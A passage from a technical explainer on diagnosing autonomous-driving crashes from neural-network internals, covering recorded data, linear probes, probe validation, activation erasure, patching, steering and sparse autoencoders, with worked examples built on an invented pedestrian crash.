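|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Network weights | No | No | No |
| Camera input | No | No | Video |
| Map version | No | No | Yes, in the traffic-violations case |
| Car's motion and controls | Partly | No | Yes |
| Random seeds and computer timing | No | No | Not specifically |
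| Detected objects or signals | No | No | Yes |
| Planned path | No | No | Yes |

NHTSA can demand far more data after a crash than a recorder must store, but it can obtain only what the company kept. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of impact, but it does not determine what the car records. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that criticized "dangerous gaps" in the agency's collection of safety data.

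### Should designers have to keep readable outputs?

Engineers disagree about how much readable intermediate outputs matter. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) notes that engineers can pinpoint a faulty module in a modular pipeline, but that it is hard to find where an error began in a network without intermediate outputs. The Tempe crash supports this argument, because without Uber's log investigators would probably not have discovered that the system discarded Herzberg's tracking history each time it gave her a new label.

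But Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also describe disadvantages of pipelines. Pipelines rely on categories that people chose, such as vehicles and lane markings, and their hand-written rules can make a car too cautious or fail in new situations. They are also expensive to develop and maintain. If a regulator required all information to pass through fixed categories, the planner might lose whatever did not fit them, and easier investigations would not justify the requirement if it made cars crash more often.

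They trained their own network to respond to distinct, limited regions of the image, so that engineers could see which regions influenced its commands. It also committed fewer infractions in simulation, which suggests that readability and performance can improve together. However, a map of influential regions does not show what the network encoded there. It might highlight the crouching man even if the network had mistaken him for litter.

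The strength of each argument depends on what a rule would require. If a rule allowed a planner to use only readable outputs, the log would be strong evidence of the information it had, but this rule would also be the most likely to reduce performance. Requiring added side outputs would restrict the design less, but investigators would still have to test whether the plan depended on them.

Regulators could instead require companies to preserve the input, commands and exact software after a crash. This seems the better starting point, because it doesn't dictate how companies design their systems and it lets investigators test any side output against the plan. Investigators would still need access to the company's software, and possibly its hardware, to replay the recorded input. Unless they or an independent laboratory could run the replay, they would have to rely on the company whose car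 had crashed.

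## Probing: reading hazards from a network's activations

If investigators can replay an incident faithfully, they can record every activation the network computed before the crash. But the activations are unlabeled numbers, and a large network produces a great many for each camera frame. Probing is a common way to find out whether they contain a particular fact, such as that a pedestrian is in the car's lane.

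### How a linear probe works

For the invented crash with the crouching man, investigators could build a probe in four steps:

1. Run the network on many recorded scenes and save the activations of one layer for each frame. The list of activations for a frame is h.
2. Label each frame 1 if a pedestrian is in the car's lane and 0 if not. The labels come from people or from a simulator, not from the network.
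3. Fit the probe to the labeled frames, leaving the driving network unchanged.
4. Test the probe on scenes from streets it was not trained on. Holding out single frames is not enough, because neighboring frames are nearly identical.

The simplest probe is linear:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns the total, x, into a score between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until the scores are close to 1 for frames with a pedestrian and close to 0 for the rest.

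Suppose a layer has only two activations, and fitting gives w = (1.5, −1.0) and b = −1.0. For a frame with activations (0.4, 0.9), the total is 0.6 − 0.9 − 1.0 = −1.3, and the score is 0.21. For a later frame with activations (2.0, 0.3), the total is 1.7 and the score is 0.85.

### When did the network encode the hazard?

To classify the failure, investigators need to compare when the network encoded the man with the last moment braking would have worked. The car was traveling at 50 km/h. If its brakes took 0.3 seconds to act and then slowed it at 6 m/s² on the wet street, it needed about 20 meters to stop, so it had to start braking about 1.5 seconds before impact.

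Investigators also need a threshold for the probe's score. They can run the probe on frames from ordinary driving with no pedestrian in the lane and choose a score, say 0.80, that only one frame in 1,000 exceeds.

| Seconds before impact | Probe score | Above 0.80? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.05 | No |
| 2.5 | 0.21 | No |
| 2.0 | 0.62 | No |
| 1.8 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.97 | Yes |
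| 0.5 | 0.99 | Yes |

The score passes 0.80 at 1.8 seconds before impact and stays above it, so the network encoded the man from then on. That is 0.3 seconds before the braking deadline, which points to a decision failure.

A stricter threshold could reverse this result. If only one ordinary frame in 10,000 scores above 0.95, and investigators use 0.95 as the threshold, the "encoded from" time becomes 1.0 second before impact. That is too late to stop, so the same activations would indicate a perception failure. Investigators should choose the threshold before they see the incident's scores, and report whether other reasonable thresholds would change the conclusion.

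A score of 0.85 describes how well the activations match those from earlier frames with pedestrians. It is not the network's own confidence, and the planner never receives it.

### What small vision-language models encode

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five models that take in images and text and answer in text. They tested one model in two versions. All had fewer than four billion parameters because the computers in cars cannot run larger ones.

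Each model has three parts. A vision encoder turns image patches into activations, a projector converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model combines them with a question and writes an answer. The researchers trained probes on every layer of the encoder and the language model, and on the projector's output.

They used the CARLA driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one concept:

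- **Presence:** whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was ahead.
- **Count:** how many pedestrians or barrels there were, from zero to four.
- **Spatial relationship:** which of a truck's blinkers was on, or which side of the road a pedestrian was on.
- **Orientation:** whether a pedestrian or a bicycle was moving left or right.

The street was the same with and without the pedestrian, so a probe could not detect pedestrians by detecting crosswalks, as it might in ordinary recordings. The researchers made 500 images for each answer at each distance, from 5 to 50 meters, and tested the probes on a simulated town not used for training.

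Presence was the easiest concept to decode. By the middle to late layers of the vision encoder, the probes were almost perfect at 5 to 20 meters but did worse at 30 to 50 meters. At 30 meters, a pedestrian took up only 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. The language model recovered some of the accuracy lost at long distances, perhaps because the question gave it information about what was relevant.

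The results for the truck's blinkers were different. When the researchers averaged the encoder's activations over the whole image, the probes performed close to chance. When they averaged the left and right halves separately, the probes did much better at 5 meters in some models. The encoder had kept enough of the image's layout to show which blinker was on, and the language model then encoded the answer explicitly in its middle layers. At 20 meters or more, too little information remained.

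The models were worst at encoding which way a pedestrian was walking. At 5 meters, some vision encoders preserved part of this information, but the language models did not turn it into a clear signal. Models trained specifically for spatial reasoning or driving had broadly the same weaknesses.

These results show why investigators need to define the hazard precisely. A probe for "pedestrian ahead" could succeed on a network that does not encode whether the pedestrian is walking into the car's lane. The system could then detect the person but lack the information that should change its plan, as in the Uber crash.

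### Decodable, but still answered wrongly

Theodoridis and colleagues then compared the models' answers with the outputs of probes trained on the final layer. They call an error a "perceptual failure" if the probe cannot decode the relevant fact and a "cognitive failure" if it can. The table gives examples with the object 5 meters away. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Question | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Interpretation |
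|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Which blinker is on? | 100% | 99.9% | No failure |
| InternVL3.5 | Which blinker is on? | 50% | 99.9% | Decodable, but answered wrongly |
| DriveFusionQA | Which blinker is on? | 50% | 89.2% | Mostly decodable, but answered wrongly |
| VST-RL | Which way is the bicycle moving? | 38% | 87.0% | Mostly decodable, but answered wrongly |
| Qwen3-VL | Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 45% | 60.5% | Mostly not decodable |

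A linear probe is especially informative at the final layer. Only one linear step separates this layer from the model's scores for each possible next word, so the researchers argue that information not encoded linearly there can no longer affect the answer.

"Cognitive failure" resembles a decision failure, except that the wrong output is a word rather than a driving action. Some of these errors may come from how the models produce words. The researchers found that fragments such as "tw" could take probability away from the correct answer, "Two". The wording of the question also mattered. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the blinkers fell from 100% to 52% when they left out the list of possible answers and compared the probabilities of the answer words directly. Investigators should therefore probe a model with the same prompt it had during the incident.

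The researchers also checked whether the probes worked outside the simulator. On 168 real photographs, probes trained on simulated images detected whether a pedestrian was present with 82% to 98% accuracy. They counted pedestrians with 62% to 90% accuracy on 52 photographs. The researchers did not run this check for blinkers or orientation, where the gaps between the models and the probes were often largest.

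The researchers also tested whether changing a model's activations along the direction the probe had learned would change its description of the scene. It usually did, but DriveFusionQA reported a different number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 valid cases, even though probes could decode the count. The researchers did not search thoroughly for the best way to change the activations, so this does not prove that the model did not use the count.

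### Predicting a failure does not explain it

A probe can also learn to predict that a car is about to fail. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Structured Representation Probe, which reads a driving network's activations for other road users, the car itself and the map. It gives each group of activations its own linear weights and combines the results into one warning score.

The researchers tested the probe on three networks in simulation. They labeled a frame positive if a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route occurred within the next two seconds. On a network called DriveTransformer, the probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.833. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. A simpler monitor, which measures how much the car's recent plans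 and controls fluctuate, scored 0.715.

The probe's advantage was less clear when it was used to give warnings. With thresholds chosen in advance on separate routes, it warned before 43.7% of DriveTransformer's failures, while the simpler monitor warned before 60.1%. On the other two networks, the probe warned before more failures than any monitor it was compared with. It gave false alarms on 5% to 6% of frames, which at 20 frames a second averages more than one such frame per second.

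Even a perfect warning would not show whether perception or decision had failed, because the labels mark frames that came shortly before a failure, not frames that contained a hazard. If the network encoded a pedestrian and the car braked safely, the frame would be labelled negative. The probe therefore learns whatever distinguishes situations that end badly, which may be the car's speed, an unstable plan or a difficult junction.

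The results suggest that the car's own state matters a lot. On DriveTransformer, a version of the probe that read only the activations for the car itself gave an average warning time of 0.704 seconds, against 0.701 for the full version, counting missed failures as zero. In the invented crash, the score might rise because the network had encoded the man but the planner was not using that information, or because the car was driving fast toward something the network had encoded as litter. Liang and colleagues state that their scores are not causal explanations.

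To diagnose a failure, investigators need probes for specific facts. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, probed driving models for vehicles' future positions. It concluded that in near-collisions, the models did not emphasize the most dangerous vehicles early enough.

### A visible difference in the activations

Students at Carnegie Mellon University tried to locate a failure without training a probe. They added speed limit, school zone and stop signs to the camera images given to a driving model called RAP. Adding the signs changed the model's planned path no more than adding an object that was not a traffic sign.

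To find out why, the students plotted the vision encoder's activations using principal component analysis, which reduces many numbers to a few so that patterns are easier to see. The plots looked different with and without a traffic sign. The students concluded that the encoder captured the signs but the planner did not use that information.

This is suggestive, but almost any visible change to an image will alter an encoder's activations. An advertisement of the same size might have produced a similar difference. A stronger test would be to train a probe to distinguish stop signs from other signs, then try it on images of new streets. If the probe succeeded, the encoder's activations would contain the information the planner needed, though the planner might still be unable to use it.

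The project also tested RAP on 144 scenes with an added jaywalking pedestrian. At 3 m/s, RAP planned to stop in 48.6% of them. When the students changed the model's input to indicate that the car was already braking at 2 m/s², the figure rose to 96.5%. They took this as evidence that the failure was not in perception. That conclusion needs a comparison with an empty road, because RAP might plan to stop whenever its input indicates braking.

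### Can the probe learn the task itself?

A high score may reflect the probe's ability to learn rather than what the network encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tested this with ELMo, an early language model. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They then created a control task by giving every distinct word a random label. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing each word's label.

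| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the neural network was much better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and left its accuracy on parts of speech almost unchanged. Using fewer training examples or penalizing large weights could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help consistently.

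Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked the least selective on a control task but the most selective in the paper's other tests. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to apply more broadly.

In driving, the closest equivalent might be to give every street a random label. If a probe could learn these labels and apply them to new frames from the same streets, it could also memorize which streets had pedestrians in the training data. Testing on new streets removes this problem, but the probe could still rely on clues such as crosswalks.

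Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple inputs already predict the fact, and the ceiling is how well the full input can predict it. The useful measure is how much of the gap the probe covers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the invented crash, the floor might come from a classifier that uses only the car's speed, the time of day and the distance to the nearest crosswalk. The ceiling might come from a separate pedestrian detector trained on the same camera images.

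Comparing a probe's score with the ceiling can change the diagnosis. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on data of a different kind. One probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information. The share recovered was about the same, at 78% before and 82% after, so the lower score didn't mean the networks had stopped encoding the information. Similarly, a probe may score poorly at dusk because the camera image contains little trace of the pedestrian. This would still be a perception failure, but the engineers might need a better camera rather than a better network.

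However, the ceiling is an estimate. If the separate detector is poor, the ceiling will be too low and the network will appear to recover more than it does.

### Information the network does not use

Networks can encode facts irrelevant to their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence followed from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still read tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same type of model trained on ordinary data.

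Much of this information came from word representations pretrained by other researchers. When the models had to learn their own representations, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, which was still better than chance and about the same whether or not tense could have been useful. In a simpler experiment, the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into strings of letters. Probes detected the letter well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

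Many driving systems use vision encoders pretrained on huge collections of images. Such an encoder may represent pedestrians, shoe brands and types of tree, whether or not the planner uses any of them.

Investigators can reduce this problem by probing the activations that the planner receives directly. This rules out, for example, information that exists only in a branch used for the car's screen. But the planner may not use everything it receives, so Belinkov recommends internal interventions, which means changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. In one study in Belinkov's review, using a probe to adjust a language model's activations improved its grammar, but in another, removing properties that probes could easily read did not always harm the model's performance much.

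### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because the network may encode it in a different form. The network OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Early work found that linear probes could not reliably read the color of the disc on each square, but nonlinear probes could. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this was because the network encoded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, not whether it was black or white.

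| Probe, on the same layer | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A probe of a driving network for "pedestrian in the left lane" might fail because the network instead encodes whether the pedestrian is in the car's planned path. Investigators should try several reasonable descriptions of the hazard before concluding that the network did not encode it.

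Nonlinear probes can find information that linear ones miss, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a positive result from a very flexible probe may come from the probe itself. Flexible probes can also do worse than linear ones when data is scarce. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports one set of tests on language models in which linear probes detected bias in 69 of 72 cases, while two types of nonlinear probe detected it in 46 and 53.

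The way researchers prepare the activations can also hide information. In the traffic-scene study, probes could barely detect the blinkers in the vision encoder when the activations were averaged over the whole image. Averaging each half of the image separately made the blinkers detectable in some models.

Ravichander and colleagues argue that a probe's negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, since a network may encode a fact without needing it. A negative result is most useful when the same probe works in similar scenes. If the probe detects 95% of crouching pedestrians on other wet streets at dusk but misses the one in the incident, a perception failure becomes much more likely. The miss is only weak evidence if the probe also misses most of the others.

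### Validating a probe on rare events

Serious crashes are rare, so investigators may have very few comparable scenes. Suppose they find ten recordings of people crouching in the road at dusk, and the probe detects the person in all ten. At 95% confidence, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. With 50 recordings and no misses, that upper limit falls to about 6%.

Simulation can provide thousands of examples, but they may be easier to classify than real ones. In some models, the probes in the traffic-scene study lost accuracy on real photographs, and those photographs contained ordinary pedestrians about 5 meters away. It would be useful to stage the incident with a dummy on a closed road and compare the probe's scores there with its scores in simulation.

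The rarity of hazards also affects how investigators should read the scores. If only 1% of training frames contain a hazard, a probe can be 99% accurate by never detecting one. Researchers often correct for this by giving the rare frames more weight, as Liang and colleagues did. But if each hazard frame counts 99 times as much as each other frame, a score of 0.5 corresponds to only about a 1% probability of a hazard. This is another reason to set the threshold using data from ordinary driving.

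Investigators already know that a pedestrian was there, but false alarms still matter because the probe's score could have risen by coincidence. In the invented crash, a camera recording ten frames a second would capture about 15 frames between the man's appearance and the braking deadline. If the probe gives a false alarm on 1% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. At 0.1%, the chance is about 1.5%. Real frames are not independent, so investigators should measure how often ordinary 1.5-second clips produce a false alarm.

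Finally, investigators could try dozens of layers, several definitions of the hazard and many thresholds until one gave the answer they wanted. A company might want to blame a supplier's camera, for example, while the supplier might want to blame the planner. To prevent this, investigators should settle on the probe and threshold using other recordings before running them on the incident.

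## Internal interventions: testing whether the network used what it encoded

In the invented crash, a probe found the crouching man in the network's activations 1.8 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. This does not show that the planner used the information. To find out, investigators can replay the incident, change the activations partway through, and see whether the plan changes. They can erase the information about the man, copy in activations from another run, or push the activations in a chosen direction.

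### Erasing a direction

A linear probe's weights, w, define a direction in the space of possible activations. The following formula removes that direction from a frame's activations, h:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Erasing the direction makes w · h′ equal 0 for every frame, so the probe gives every frame the same score. In the earlier example with two activations, w was (1.5, −1.0) and a frame with a pedestrian had activations (2.0, 0.3). Erasure changes those activations to about (0.75, 1.13), and the probe's score falls from 0.85 to 0.27, the same as for an empty road.

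Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because others may carry the same fact. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a new probe after each erasure and erased its direction too. They stopped when a linear probe could do no better than always guessing the most common answer. They did this on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and measured how well it still predicted words.

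| Erased property | Probe's accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After erasing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

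BERT encoded where phrases start, but erasing this information did not harm its performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer. Across the six properties they tested, the probes' accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure.

The last column is needed because erasing many directions harms accuracy regardless of what they encode. As a second check, the researchers gave BERT the erased property back as a separate input and retrained its final step. When the erased property was detailed part of speech, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so most of the damage probably came from losing that property.

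In a crash inquiry, investigators would take the activations the planner receives, erase the directions that encode the pedestrian, and compare the new plan with the original. Suppose the original plan slowed the car from 50 to 45 km/h and the new one keeps it at 50. The planner then used the information but gave it too little weight, which would be a decision failure. If the plan does not change, the planner may have ignored the pedestrian, which would also be a decision failure.

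If the erasure leaves the plan unchanged, investigators should repeat it on similar scenes in which the car braked. If the car no longer brakes in those scenes, the planner normally depends on the erased directions but did not respond to them in the incident. If the car still brakes, investigators may have erased the wrong directions, and the result for the incident means little.

A network can also use information badly. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) deleted road users one at a time and measured how much a driving network's plan changed. Road users that the paper had flagged as irrelevant to the car's safe path had an average influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for relevant ones. A changed plan therefore shows that the network used information about a road user, but doesn't show whether it used that information sensibly.

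### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations in one run with those from another:

h(incident) ← h(donor)

The network then continues from the copied activations. For the invented crash, the donor could be a run on the same street at the same speed, but in which the man stands upright and the car brakes. Investigators would copy the activations that the vision encoder passes to the planner and leave the planner's other inputs, such as the car's speed and the memory of earlier frames, as they were in the incident.

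If the car now brakes, the planner can respond to a clear representation of a pedestrian, so the fault probably lies in what the encoder gave it. If the car still does not brake, something in the planner or its other inputs outweighs that representation, which points to a decision failure. This is the same as the first counterfactual test, except that it changes activations instead of a readable description. Copying everything the planner receives would be uninformative because it would reproduce the donor's plan.

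The change can also be partial:

share transferred = (original speed − patched speed) / (original speed − donor speed)

If the original plan ends at 50 km/h, the donor's at 10 and the patched plan at 20, the patch has closed 75% of the gap. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies a similar measure to robots. The paper replaces the input that a robot's action generator receives from its vision and language network, and measures how far the planned path shifts. Both runs use the same random noise, so that chance differences between them are not mistaken for an effect of the replacement.

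In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) extended patching to whole tasks in vision-language-action models, which control a robot using images and a written instruction. They recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them in at every step while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

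The effect also appeared on a real robot arm running π0.5. With copied activations, the arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the tasks swapped. It never did so without the copied activations, and random changes of the same size produced the recorded task in 1 of 48 runs.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position, sometimes closing its hand on empty air. The copied activations evidently encoded a path to fixed coordinates rather than a general instruction to pick up the object.

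The same could happen in a crash inquiry if the donor's activations already contain a finished braking plan, because the car will then brake whether or not its planner can handle a crouching man. Investigators should therefore copy from as early a layer as possible and choose a donor scene that differs from the incident only in how visible or recognizable the man is.

### Adding a direction

Steering pushes the activations along a chosen direction, v, with a strength, α:

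h′ = h + αv

The direction might be a probe's weights, or the average difference between scenes with and without a pedestrian. If adding it makes the car brake, that representation can affect the plan. If nothing happens, the planner may be unable to respond, or it may not use that direction.

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) steered three transformer networks that forecast how road users will move. They compared activations for opposite cases, such as low and high speed or left and right turns, and used the main difference as the steering direction. Adding this direction to the activations changed the forecasts while keeping them physically feasible.

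They also built the directions from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into separate features. This made the forecasts change more nearly in proportion to α, which would help an investigator judge how strong a signal the planner needed.

### Correcting predictions in driving networks

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* combines probes and steering to test whether driving networks use their predictions of other vehicles. It covers three kinds of driving policy (networks that choose or forecast a vehicle's movements). The first imitates recorded human driving (behavior cloning), and the second learned by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The third, SMART, forecasts the paths of many vehicles at once, and the researchers treated one of those vehicles as the car under study.

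The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid of squares, each 12.5 meters wide. They then trained linear probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. As a baseline, they trained similar probes on the policies' raw inputs.

The probes did better on the policies' activations than on the raw inputs, but they were still weak. For the cloned policy, their F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, stayed below 10%. Probes for the car's own future position scored above 50%. With more training data, the policies became better at ignoring distant vehicles but did not clearly single out those getting closer.

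The researchers next examined what the probes detected before collisions, in the cloned and reinforcement-learning policies only. For each square of the grid, they calculated:

relative signal = (w − a) / a

Here w is the probability the probe gave that square shortly before a collision, and a is its average over whole episodes. In the cloned policy, the signal was weak and scattered at four, three and two seconds before impact, and became concentrated near the colliding vehicle only in the last second (10 steps). The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but with far fewer collisions to average.

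A prediction one second before impact would have been too late in the invented crash, where the car had to start braking 1.5 seconds before impact. The paper calls these episodes planning failures, but by the definition used so far, a prediction that comes too late is a perception failure. The evidence that the predictions came too late is limited because such weak probes may have missed an earlier signal.

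To test whether the predictions mattered, the researchers steered them:

g′ = g + α · (mean probe direction)

In this formula, g is the list of activations for one other vehicle at an early layer. The mean probe direction is the average of the probe weights for the chosen future positions, one to four seconds ahead. A second probe at a later layer decoded where the car itself planned to go.

In "adaptiveness" cases, the researchers moved another vehicle's predicted position, usually into the car's path, and checked whether the plan adapted. In "recovery" cases, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one and checked whether the plan improved.

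| Policy | Plan adapted to a changed prediction | Plan recovered after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) |

The recovery cases are the closest to a crash inquiry because they test whether the policy would have planned well with a correct prediction. It did in 20 of 34 cases, so the wrong prediction probably caused the bad plan in those. In the other 14, the planner may have been at fault, or the intervention may not have corrected the prediction in a form the planner could use.

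How often the cloned policy responded as required also varied with the kind of response, a difference that a single overall rate would hide. It changed its route in 20 of the 23 adaptiveness cases that required it and slowed down in 4 of 5, but sped up in only 4 of 15.

The study has two main limits. First, the policies receive other vehicles as numbers, such as their speed, size and position, so they cannot mistake a man for litter, and the study tests prediction rather than seeing. Second, the researchers measured the effect with another probe rather than from driving, so the experiment shows that the decoded plan changed but not that the car would have steered or braked differently. The paper gives examples in which a random prediction replaced the correct one, but it does not report how often random predictions changed the plan.

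In a separate test that did measure driving, the researchers removed all other vehicles from the simulation. The cloned and reinforcement-learning policies then left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier. The policies seem to have relied partly on the mere presence of traffic.

The project began with a smaller study by Jeon, Kim and colleagues, *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*. They probed a single type of policy and left interventions to later work.

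### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, investigators have to choose a fact in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring patterns in the activations without labels. It is meant to deal with superposition, in which a network represents more facts than it has activations, so that each activation mixes several of them. The autoencoder turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list of features, f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

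f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers that the autoencoder learns by minimizing:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the features)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes having many active features. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the most active features. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to, and can steer the network by turning features up or down.

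Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied this to a planner that uses a single front camera. They first edited images, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. Then they increased the activation of the same features without editing the image and measured the change in planned braking.

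The two changes went in the same direction in 61% of interventions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Many features that responded to a red light or a pedestrian evidently had little consistent effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues tested only plans for recorded images, so the car never had to deal with the consequences of a changed plan.

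In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to use features to diagnose failures. Suppose a robot's gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. The robot may have misjudged where the bowl was, or it may have decided to close the gripper too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is on while the one for "gripper near bowl" is off, their method reports an early closing decision.

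To check the features for movement, researchers held them at a high value while a simulated robot ran. On the OpenVLA model, this worked for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random directions had little effect.

On π0.5, the effect was reversed. One feature was normally active when the arm was about to move in a particular direction, but when the researchers turned it up, the share of steps with that movement fell from 36% to 6%. A feature can therefore predict an action and still make it less likely, so investigators have to test the direction of the effect rather than assume it from the feature's name.

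The features detected failing π0.5 runs with a ROC-AUC of 0.991, but they were much less useful for explaining why runs failed. A language model that wrote diagnoses from the features named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited set of concepts they had named. They also tested interventions only on the features for decisions, not on those for facts such as "gripper near bowl", although distinguishing a misjudged position from a premature decision depends on both kinds of feature.

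### Unnatural activations

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real scene would produce. The network's response may then tell us little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders, all produced activations outside the network's usual range.

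This can happen even when every copied number is normal. Suppose a network's natural activations, plotted as points, fill a circle of radius 1. One point lies at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the center.

The researchers also built a tiny network in which such a change gives a misleading result. They shifted the activations for examples of class B toward class A, and the network classified them as A. But for some examples, it did so through a unit that no real example of A activated. When they moved the altered activations back into the natural range, the effect disappeared. In a driving network, shifting activations toward "pedestrian" could similarly trigger braking through a path that no real pedestrian would activate.

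Some unnatural changes are harmless because later layers ignore them. For the rest, Grant, Han and colleagues recommend reporting how far the intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeating the intervention in other contexts. Investigators can also move the altered activations back toward that range and check whether the effect remains. Random changes of the same size are a useful control, but they cannot rule out a hidden path that responds only to the chosen direction.

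Copying a whole layer from a real scene reduces the problem, because the network once produced those activations. But it may never have produced them together with the incident's speed, route and memory.

### Backup pathways

A network may store the same information in several places, so erasing one copy may leave the plan unchanged even though the network depends on the information. In the robot study by Grant, Zhao and Wang, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs, depending on the model. They interpret this as a sign that several features encode the same concept.

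Amnesic probing tries to erase every copy of the information, but this makes the test less specific. To remove one grammatical property from BERT, Elazar and colleagues had to erase 738 directions, and word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Erasing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the drop was not specific to that property. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find.

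An unchanged plan is therefore weaker evidence than a changed one. It becomes stronger evidence if investigators erase the hazard from everything the planner receives and the same erasure stops the car from braking in comparable scenes.

### A possible route and the route taken

Steering may show that a pedestrian signal can make the car brake, but not that the signal could affect braking during the incident. Networks often use information in some situations but not in others. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes work on the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which encodes the best move several turns ahead. Patching showed that the program's output depended on this information only in certain positions.

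The robot models processed their instructions in much the same way. Probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Without an instruction, one model still succeeded 96% of the time on tasks where the scene made the goal obvious, but 12% of the time on tasks where the goal was unclear from the scene.

Investigators should ideally intervene on a replay of the incident, at the moment when braking would still have worked. They can also compare how strongly they must steer the network's activations to make the car brake with how strong the signal is in ordinary scenes. For example, the total inside the pedestrian probe might have been 1.7 in the incident, when it is usually about 4 as the car brakes for a pedestrian and has never exceeded 6.

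| Probe total at which the car starts to brake in the replay | Likely reading |
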